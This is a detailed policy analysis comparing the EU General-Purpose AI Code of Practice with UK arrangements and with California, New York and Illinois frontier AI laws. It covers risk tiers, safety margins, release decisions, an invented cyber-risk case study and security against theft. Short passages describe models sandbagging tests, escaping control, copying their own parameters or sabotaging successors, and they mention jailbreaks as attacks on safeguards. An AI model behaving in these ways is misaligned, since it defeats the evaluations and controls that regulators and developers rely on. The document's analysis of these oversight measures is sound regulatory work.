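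The closest thing to a frontier AI law is a clause that the government proposed on 19 October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation, after the government consults industry.

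Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models, require them to run tests and impose sanctions if they refused. These powers would apply through critical infrastructure, because a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its model. Smith opposes the clause and has reason to stress its reach, but a broad power with the details left for later can allow wide use even if its stated purpose is modest.

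The bill was still going through Parliament in late November, when the Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Even if the clause becomes law, it will address cyber risk through the companies' customers and will not create general duties like those the EU and California impose on frontier developers.

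The committee's report lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reports, independent verification of safety claims and a power to halt deployment. But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He argued that no single country could pass such a law and that the UK might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried.

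### Access and enforceability

The UK dispute shows what governments hope to gain from voluntary arrangements and what they risk. The first advantage is speed. The White House had its framework about two months after the executive order, whereas the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began two years after the AI Act entered into force. Testers can also change their methods as soon as models change, without new legislation.

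Another advantage is that governments hold classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that companies need to recognise dangerous capabilities. A company may also share more with a technical institute that cannot fine it for what the tests reveal. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because the role would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body.

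The same paper still proposes a narrow law on frontier safety. The law would leave thresholds, tests and reporting formats to a competent authority, which could update them as the technology develops. AISI would keep to technical work. This division would preserve most of the flexibility of voluntary testing while giving the state a remedy when a company withdraws.

UK officials fear that even a separate regulator could end AISI's early access to American models, according to Constantin. The fear is reasonable for a country with no leading developer of its own, but it also exposes a weakness in the present system. If companies would withdraw their models in response to a new regulator, AISI's access already depends on the government not asking for too much. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, argues that Britain's bargaining position is stronger than this and that Parliament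 can still set terms for AI sold in the country.

The available figures suggest that most new models still reach the UK and the EU without delay. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The UK had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. Even if the AI Act caused the whole gap, it would account for four releases in every hundred. These figures give little support to the idea that a frontier law by itself would keep most new models out of a country. They do not measure the effect of compulsory testing before release, which could be larger.

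## How voluntary commitments gain legal effect

A government can attach legal consequences to a voluntary commitment. The EU and California did this in opposite orders. The EU first set legal duties, then had independent experts write a voluntary code that companies may use to show they meet those duties. In California, companies first promised to publish safety frameworks, among other things, and the legislature later made publishing one a legal duty.

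### The gap that the Code fills

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model and covers documentation, copyright and information about training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, above all to assess and mitigate that risk, but it does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

The EU AI Act leaves the details of providers' duties to codes of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate the drafting of these codes, which should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. For systemic risk, they should cover the types of risk and the procedures for assessing and managing them. The AI Office may invite providers to help draft a code and to sign it once it is ready. The codes were due by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began to apply.

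### Writing the Code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office chose the experts for their expertise and independence, including their lack of financial interests, as Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues explain in their *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). As chairs and vice-chairs, they led four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards.

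The work began with a public consultation that drew 427 submissions. A survey on the first draft drew 354 responses, and one on the second drew 336. The chairs also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament, and held workshops for model providers. They took comments on the third draft until 30 March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July, more than two months late according to Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission*.

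The third draft had 16 systemic-risk commitments for providers of these models, and the final chapter has ten. Some of the reduction came from merging commitments. For example, assessment throughout a model's lifecycle was a separate commitment in the draft and is now part of the first commitment, on the safety framework.

The final wording is also more exact about timing. The draft commitment was to assess risk "at appropriate points" in the lifecycle, particularly before release. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* commits signatories to lighter tests at trigger points they choose, and to a full assessment at least once before the model goes on the market.

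The draft's preamble stated that providers still had to assess and mitigate systemic risks that no specific measure addressed. The final chapter's recitals omit this statement and instead call for every measure to be interpreted in light of the aim to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The omission probably makes little legal difference, because the Act itself imposes the duty.

By the third draft, the chairs had left out the key performance indicators mentioned in Article 56 and tightened the reporting commitments instead. The indicators would have given the AI Office figures for judging whether the Code works. Leaving them out spares companies from chasing crude targets, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the Code has reduced any risk.

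Campaigners complained that industry had too much influence on the text. Their best evidence is that the chairs' summary of the process lists workshops for providers but none specifically for civil society groups. The chairs could answer that civil society took part in the working groups and surveys, and that no company drafted the text. The number of submissions doesn't settle the dispute because it doesn't show whose comments changed the text. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for that chapter wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but still considered the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

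### What a signature changes

The Commission enforces the AI Act, and the Code gives signatories a way of proving compliance that the Commission has already accepted. Signing does not create separate fines for breaking the Code. A signatory mainly has to show the AI Office that it follows the Code, while a company that has not signed must show both that it follows its own method and that this method is good enough to meet the Act.

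This protection is limited, because the chapter's first objective states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission could still find a breach of Article 55 if a signatory carried out every measure but its model turned out to have a dangerous ability that the company had good reason to look for and did not. Conversely, a signatory that sends its framework to the AI Office a week late has departed from the Code but has not necessarily broken the Act.

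The advantages of signing may go beyond paperwork. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories also have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. Through it, they can raise questions with the regulator that the text leaves open.

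According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta declined. But not signing puts a company at a disadvantage, so the Code is much less voluntary than the Seoul commitments.

### Signatories and refusals

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. A later version of the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories, but by September 2026 the list had only 21. Eight little-known firms had disappeared from it and one had joined.

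The 21 signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Most of these others probably have no model with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter does not apply to them for now. The absences among developers of the most advanced models are more informative. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba were still not on the list in September 2026.

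xAI could sign the Safety and Security chapter alone because the final Code consists of three separate chapters. According to TechInformed, the company accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". For systemic risk, xAI is therefore in the same position as OpenAI or Google.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on 18 July 2025 that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reported. Kaplan also pointed to "Stop the Clock", a petition in which 40 large businesses asked for a delay to the Act. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* described a wider complaint from companies that the EU's digital rules were too burdensome.

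Kaplan's point about scope has some basis. The Code asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far, and the Act does not explicitly require such forecasts. But Article 56 calls for codes that set out measures and procedures, so a code that merely repeated the Act would not have met that requirement. His point about uncertainty is harder to accept as a reason for refusing to sign, because although following the Code does not guarantee compliance, a company that follows its own method has even less assurance.

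The drafters also responded to the complaint about burden, undertaking to avoid any measure whose burden was excessive for its purpose and to allow simpler ways of complying for small companies. They wrote the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to deal with systemic risk. They warned that this assumption could fail if the Commission left the compute threshold unchanged, because hundreds of models might pass it within a few years. The complaint would then be much stronger, since a chapter written for the richest laboratories would apply to companies with far fewer staff.

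Despite its objection to one EU code, Meta signed another in 2026, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission.

### Adequacy, common rules and technical standards

Officials had to check whether the Code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 before it could serve as accepted proof of compliance. The Commission gave a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* explains that the AI Board assessed the Code separately and that the Code remains subject to monitoring and possible changes. The check covered only the Code's text, not whether any signatory follows it.

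The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since changed this procedure. Under the original Act, the AI Office and the Board assessed a code together. Now the Commission decides, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Because the Act treats the AI Office as part of the Commission, in practice the member states' representatives on the Board now advise on the assessment instead of sharing in it. The new wording also drops a clause that let the Commission approve a code by a formal act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. These changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

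Article 56 also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself, subject to a vote by a committee of member states, if nobody had finished a code by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office had found it inadequate. Those rules would have bound every provider, including Meta. This gave companies a reason to take part in the drafting, because the likely alternative to a voluntary code was binding rules. The Commission appears to retain this power if it later finds a code inadequate.

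Harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, may eventually replace the Code in its central role. A company that follows such a standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that it meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. This protection is stronger than what the Code offers, and a company such as Meta could use it without signing anything.

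*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes the Code as an aid to compliance while outside bodies develop these standards. The third draft of the Code called it a possible "bridge" to them. The Code may have to serve this purpose for some time. Standards for high-risk AI systems were so late that the Omnibus cites the delay as a reason for amending the Act. Standards for systemic risk are a separate project, and arguably a harder one, because experts still disagree about how to measure many of the dangers.

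Until then, the Code has to keep up with the models. The chairs recommended reviewing it at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Their July 2025 statement gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. Updating the Code may not be enough, because signatories would have to sign any new version, according to the third draft. A company could in principle stay with the old version and argue that it was still adequate.

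### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California had no general duty like Article 55 that it could attach a code to. State Senator Scott Wiener first tried to create such a duty with SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut such a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how people used them.

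Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose "workable guardrails", according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. Their final report, of 17 June 2025, found growing evidence that AI models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and growing evidence for concerns about loss of control. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach.

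This was a large change from SB 1047, under which the state would have judged whether a release was too dangerous. Under the new approach, companies design their own safety measures, and officials mainly need to determine whether a company's conduct matches its statements.

Wiener put this into SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The amendments, announced on 9 July 2025, the day before the Code appeared, required the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions to protect intellectual property. Wiener said the amendments would "codify" voluntary agreements that companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, and create a level playing field. The fairness argument is a good one, because a company that keeps an expensive promise is at a disadvantage against a rival that quietly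 drops it, and a legal duty removes part of that disadvantage.

The bill changed again before Newsom signed it in September. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened it and that lawmakers had traded away provisions on safety and liability. SB 53 also selects models by their training compute, so it did not meet the governor's objection about size.

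California law makes a formerly voluntary pledge binding by requiring large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Suppose such a developer's framework states that it will not release a model capable of helping novices make biological weapons until outside experts have tested the safeguards. If it released the model without those tests, it would break its promise under the Seoul commitments and could expect criticism, and it would also violate California law.

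The same mechanism gives companies a reason to draft cautiously, since a precise promise now carries a legal risk that a vague one mostly avoids. If a framework states only that the company "may consider" outside tests, releasing a model without them is not a violation. A company can also revise its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Enforceability could therefore make some frameworks vaguer than they were as pledges.

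### What each route fixes in advance

| | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed text | Independent experts, subject to the Commission's assessment | Each company, for itself |
| Can a company decline? | Yes, but it must prove compliance with the AI Act in another way | No, if it is a large frontier developer |
| Fixed in advance | Steps of the assessment, certain risks that every signatory must examine, contents and deadlines of the framework | Topics of the framework, definition of catastrophic risk, duty to publish and comply |
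| Left to the company | Risk tiers, criteria for acceptable risk, trigger points for lighter tests | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| Who can read the framework | AI Office, without redactions | The public, with redactions |

The Code specifies far more of the procedure than SB 53 does. A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must also review the framework at least every 12 months.

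Both routes let the company propose an answer to the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable. Under the Code, the company defines its own systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability at which it must add stronger safeguards. It must justify these tiers to the AI Office, and its framework as a whole must be "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office can object that a tier is too lax. California's attorney general can show that a company departed from its framework, but has no comparable standard for arguing that the framework itself was too weak.

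The EU's approach protects better against undemanding frameworks, but only if the regulator has staff who can tell a weak tier from a strong one. The chairs called for a 100-person safety unit at the AI Office to do this kind of work. California's approach requires less expertise, because it is usually easier to prove that a company broke a commitment than that the commitment was inadequate.

If a company subject to both the EU and California rules writes a single framework, with tiers strict enough to satisfy the AI Office, and publishes it in California, those tiers become commitments that the state's attorney general can enforce. To avoid this, the company has to keep two frameworks and explain to anyone who compares them why the public one is weaker.

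## Assessing risk, adding safeguards and deciding whether to release

The first six of the ten commitments in the Code's Safety and Security chapter form a cycle. A signatory writes down how it will judge its models, identifies their risks, measures those risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the cycle. California, New York and Illinois tell large developers which topics a framework must cover but let them choose the method.

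### Writing the framework

A framework is useful mainly because the company commits itself before it has seen a model's test results. In the Code's safety chapter, Samwald and colleagues require it to contain:

- the trigger points for lighter tests during a model's life, with reasons for choosing them;
- the risk tiers, and any other criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable;
- the safeguards the company would need at each tier;
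- a forecast of when the company will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far;
- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to go ahead;
- who is responsible for managing the risks, and how the company will update the framework.

Trigger points can depend on time, training compute, stage of development or wider user access. For example, a company might run automated tests each time it doubles a model's training compute. If the results are worrying, it has to test more widely or deeply, or carry out the full assessment.

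The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies can use estimates they produce together. They must state their assumptions and uncertainties. Forecasts matter because some safeguards take a long time to build. A company that expects to reach the next tier in six months may need to start improving its protection against theft now.

The whole framework must be "state-of-the-art", a term used throughout the chapter. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available, and the state of the art as going beyond that to the forefront of research, governance and technology. A signatory therefore can't defend a weak test by saying that its competitors use it too. It can use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk, and it must be able to justify its choice to the AI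 Office on request. The Code doesn't list state-of-the-art methods, so the signatory and the regulator can disagree about what the term requires at a given time.

METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, published a sample framework based on the Code in August 2025, with example wording and blanks for companies to fill in. In November, METR revised it to cover SB 53 too, and warned that it did not consider the sample state of the art or believe that it reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company could follow such a template closely and still fall short of the Code, because meeting the Code's requirements is harder than reproducing its headings.

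### Identifying the risks

Signatories must always examine four risks, which Appendix 1.4 of the chapter specifies:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to obtain or much more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
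- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

A company can't skip any of these four risks, even if it thinks its model is harmless in that respect. This was a change in July 2025. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on drafts of the Code, wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that no company's framework then dealt comprehensively with all four.

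The company must also search for other systemic risks. It starts with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and harm to animals ("non-human welfare"). The company then considers the nature and possible sources of each risk. A risk deserves more attention if it can develop faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks or cause permanent damage. Sources can include the model's abilities, its tendencies (such as misleading people) and its circumstances, such as the tools it can use and how many people use it.

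This search can produce a short list, because a risk counts only if it is specific to the most advanced models. If a new model writes convincing but false medical advice, and models from several years ago do this equally well, the company can probably leave that risk to other laws.

For each remaining risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be appropriate.

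### Testing and estimating

The analysis combines information about the world with tests of the model. A company looks at past incidents, scientific literature, competitors' models and expert opinion, and uses what it learns to design the tests. The tests can be sets of questions, practical tasks, attempts by experts to provoke dangerous behaviour, or studies that compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Some testing has to be open-ended, because a fixed test can miss an ability that nobody expected.

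The hardest part is finding out what a model can do at its best. A model can perform badly because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little computation, or because it refused. It can also underperform on purpose when it detects a test, which is known as sandbagging. The Code therefore requires testers to at least match the skill and tools of the attackers in the scenario. They should also have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests that 20 business days or more is enough for most risks and test methods. Outside evaluators must normally run tests too.

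Next, the company traces how the model could lead to the harm, which the Code calls risk modelling, and estimates how likely and severe that harm is. The estimate can be a number, such as a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, or a word such as "moderate". According to AI Frontiers, companies had typically measured what a model could do and compared the result with a threshold, without estimating the risk itself. But a model with modest hacking ability and 100 million users may be more dangerous than a stronger one that only ten laboratories can use.

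Allowing companies to estimate risk in words makes this step much weaker. Two companies can both report a "moderate" risk and mean probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred. A numerical range at least gives the AI Office something to question, even if it might be little better than a guess.

The company has to continue its analysis after release by monitoring how its model behaves and how people use it. In July 2026, the AI Office and signatories discussed how this information could supplement the tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

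### Tiers, margins and the decision to proceed

For each risk, the company must define at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company can use other criteria, unless the risk is one of the four specified risks.

The company then applies the tiers with a safety margin. The margin must at least allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that attackers get round the safeguards. The Code gives no formula or minimum for the margin. The company must also find the overall systemic risk acceptable, so it cannot approve several moderately serious risks one at a time without adding them up.

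Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before proceeding. This can mean holding the model back, restricting its use, or withdrawing it if it is already on the market. The signatory must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

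This resembles the Seoul promise not to deploy a model if the company cannot reduce its risks enough. But the Code requires the company to justify its decision to the AI Office in each model's Model Report.

### Safeguards against misuse

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that hold up when people attack them, for instance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) or by retraining the model. Its examples include:

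- removing dangerous material from the training data;
- filtering what users ask and what the model answers;
- training the model to refuse certain requests;
- giving access first to vetted users and widening it gradually;
- making the model's written reasoning easier to inspect.

The company chooses among these safeguards and can use others, including newer techniques for keeping AI agents safe when they deal with one another. Its choice has to suit the way it releases the model, which is hardest for open-weight models. A filter on the company's servers does nothing once people run the model on their own machines, and anyone with the parameters can try to train the refusals away. The company would have to rely mostly on safeguards inside the model, such as careful selection of training data, or show that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

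### An invented model and its cyber risk

The company, the model and all the figures in this example are invented. The company wants to release a closed model called Kestrel and has reached the cyber offence part of its assessment.

Its framework measures hacking ability with simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. A model reaches tier 1 if it completes half of 40 attacks on ordinary business networks, and tier 2 if it completes half of 20 attacks on the well-defended networks of power companies. The company applies a safety margin of ten percentage points, so it treats either tier as reached at 40%.

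In the main scenario, a criminal gang with few skilled hackers uses Kestrel to break into dozens of hospitals at once and demand ransoms. The company studies similar past attacks and finds that the gang would most need help breaking into networks and spreading through them, so its tests concentrate on these steps. The testers use a version of Kestrel that doesn't refuse requests and give it the hacking tools a gang could buy.

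Kestrel completes 17 of the 40 attacks on business networks, or 42.5%. This is below tier 1 but inside the margin, so the company has to treat Kestrel as a tier 1 model. The company estimates that, without safeguards, there is a 2% to 6% chance each year of an attack like the one in the scenario, with damage of €200 million to €1 billion.

Under the company's framework, the risk from a tier 1 model is acceptable only if expert testers trying to defeat the safeguards complete no more than 10% of the attacks. The company trains Kestrel to refuse and adds filters, but the testers still complete seven attacks, so under Measure 4.2 it can't release the model yet. It then restricts the hacking-related functions to vetted security firms and starts monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns. In the next round, the testers complete two attacks. The company lowers its estimate of the yearly risk to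 between 0.2% and 1% and decides to release Kestrel with these restrictions.

| Invented test | Limit in the framework | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 business networks, no safeguards | 50%, or 40% with the margin | 17 (42.5%) | Tier 1 reached |
| 20 power company networks, no safeguards | 50%, or 40% with the margin | 1 (5%) | Tier 2 not reached |
| 40 business networks, first safeguards | No more than 10% | 7 (17.5%) | No release |
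| 40 business networks, stronger safeguards | No more than 10% | 2 (5%) | Release with restrictions |

Every step follows the Code's procedure, but the outcome depends heavily on numbers the company picked. With a margin of five points, tier 1 would have started at 45%, Kestrel would have stayed below it, and the framework would not have required the extra safeguards.

The sample is also small. If the 40 networks are a random sample of possible targets, 17 successes are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate from about 27% to just under 60%. The company's ten-point margin doesn't cover this statistical uncertainty, let alone poor testing. Testing about 100 networks would narrow the range to roughly ten points either side. The final test has the same problem, because two successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, well above the 10%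 limit. The AI Office would have good grounds to ask for more tests before accepting the company's conclusion.

### Protection against theft

Safeguards on access do little if someone steals the model and runs it without them. Commitment 6 requires each signatory to set a security goal that specifies which attackers its protection is meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The glossary describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

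Hackers working for governments are not on this minimum list. But a company must add any other attackers it expects, given its models' current and future abilities. A developer of one of the most capable models would therefore find it hard to justify leaving out government hackers. Insiders include AI models as well as employees, since a model might copy its own parameters to another computer or sabotage the training of a successor.

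Appendix 4 lists specific measures for meeting the goal. The company keeps a register of every place that stores the parameters, encrypts them, limits who and what can access them, and reviews those permissions at least every six months. It checks the backgrounds of staff with access and runs models in sandboxes, closed environments that the models should not be able to leave. It also has security teams attack its defences. A company can replace a listed measure with another that meets the same objective, and can phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable.

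Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But "inferior" is ambiguous, because a model can be worse than an open-weight model at most tasks and better at designing viruses. The sensible reading is that a model is exempt only if it is no better in any dangerous respect, but the text does not say so. The exemption will also cover more models whenever a stronger open-weight model appears, so one company can end other companies' security commitments for their weaker models by publishing its own model's parameters.

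### Similarly safe or safer models

A company that has fully assessed a large model can do less for a smaller version of it. The Code calls the smaller version a "similarly safe or safer model" if it meets three conditions when compared with the model already assessed, the "safe reference model". The company must foresee no materially different risk scenario. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially increase the risk. And the company must know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

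The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model can qualify on manipulation but not on cyber offence. If it qualifies, the company doesn't need outside evaluators to test it for that risk. A company may release several sizes of the same model within weeks, so this saves work where the risk is low.

The reference model can be one that went through the full process or any model that was on the market before the Code appeared on 10 July 2025. These older models may never have been assessed under the Code. The company must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, which is a lower standard than showing that they are acceptable. This concession was probably necessary at the start, when no model had completed the process. It should matter less each year, because new models that outperform those of mid-2025 cannot use them as a reference.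 If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

### What US frameworks must contain

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 on frameworks, lists ten topics. A large frontier developer has to describe how it approaches:

1. national and international standards and industry best practice;
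2. thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. safeguards based on the results of its assessments;
4. a review of assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. assessments by third parties;
6. updates to the framework;
7. protection of unreleased parameters against theft and tampering;
8. critical safety incidents;
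9. internal governance;
10. catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get round oversight.

New York copied California's list of topics, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A single vague sentence on thresholds might satisfy California's wording but would be hard to defend as detailed in New York. Illinois will require a framework on ten topics from 2028, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's core requirements as substantially the same as the other two states'.

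Most of the Code's topics therefore have a counterpart in the state laws. The difference is in how much each text settles.

| Step | The Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to examine | Four specified risks, plus any others the company finds | Catastrophic risk, as the law defines it |
| Thresholds | Measurable, based on capabilities, at least one not yet reached | The company describes its own |
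| Probability and severity | The company must estimate both | No equivalent |
| Safety margin | Required, size left to the company | No equivalent |
| Forecast of the next tier | Required | No equivalent |
| Safeguards | Must withstand attack | The company describes how it applies them |
| Security | Goal with a minimum list of attackers | The company describes its practices |
| Decision | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | The company describes its review |

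Kestrel's developer could satisfy the California list with a much shorter document. The document would need to state that the developer tests hacking ability, what its threshold is and how it responds when a model crosses it, but would not need to include a margin or an estimate of the damage. If the developer had published its EU framework in California, releasing the model after the first round of safeguards would have broken California law.

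### The release ban that New York dropped

None of the three state laws prohibits a company from releasing a dangerous model. California requires a company to describe how it reviews its assessments before deployment, but does not dictate the result of that review. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047, and described its approach as very light-touch. New York and Illinois require disclosure statements regardless of how dangerous a model is.

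The original bill passed by New York's legislature, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), did bar large developers from releasing or using a frontier model where this posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. A first violation could cost up to $10 million and later ones up to $30 million, ten times the present maximums.

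The bill also required a safety protocol to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk" if they worked, and required the company to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. A prosecutor could therefore have argued that a protocol was inadequate.

Governor Hochul signed the act on condition that lawmakers amend it. They introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026 and finished passing them on 11 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced the entire original article with one modelled on California's law. They removed the ban and the requirement that protections be adequate. The new section on developers' duties covers frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The act now defines a framework simply as written protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic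 risks".

Hochul's objection that the bill lacked specificity applies well to the ban. "Unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold, and a company would have learned whether its judgement was reasonable only when a court ruled on it, perhaps after a disaster. American negligence law also relies on reasonableness, though, and companies in other dangerous industries operate under that standard. The ban would also have given AI developers a reason to be careful about dangers their frameworks did not mention.

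Measure 4.2 of the Code is the nearest thing to a release ban in any of these texts. The company first judges the risk by criteria it has written, and the AI Office can then dispute its reasoning. New York's original bill would instead have let a court decide whether the risk was unreasonable, whatever the company thought.

### Can companies judge their own models?

The Code's critics object mainly to that order of events. AI Frontiers calls the Code a major advance but objects that companies still define their own tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Papadatos argues that AI regulators should work towards explicit limits of this kind, but concedes that they are hard to set for every risk at present.

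The drafters have given only a partial reply. The joint statement by the chairs and vice-chairs, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), mentions legal constraints and trade-offs but does not discuss who should set the tiers. One constraint, according to the European Commission, is that the Code may not create new obligations or extend those in the AI Act. The Act sets no level of acceptable risk, so a fixed limit in the Code would probably have drawn the same complaint about scope that Meta made about the actual text. The chapter's recitals add a scientific reason, that finding the most effective methods for making these models safe "remains an evolving challenge".

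The scientific reason is sound for probabilities. Aviation regulators have records of a vast number of flights and understand how aircraft parts fail. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted attacks, and a few weeks of testing cannot show that a disaster will happen less than once in a thousand years. A legal limit on probability would mostly reward companies that are good at producing reassuring estimates.

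It is less convincing as an argument against common tiers. A regulator can require every company to use the same 100 simulated networks, and to add certain safeguards once its model breaks into 40 of them, without knowing the probability of a disaster. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as compute thresholds are, but it would be the same for everyone. The main disadvantages are that tests become outdated quickly and that developers who know the test can train their models for it.

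The other half of the criticism, that companies assess their own models, applies less to the Code than to the state laws. Signatories run their own tests, but outside evaluators normally test the models too, and the AI Office receives the results and the reasoning behind them. An official who read Kestrel's file could see that the margin was thin and the sample small. California's attorney general could not object to either weakness if the company had followed its own rules and described them honestly.

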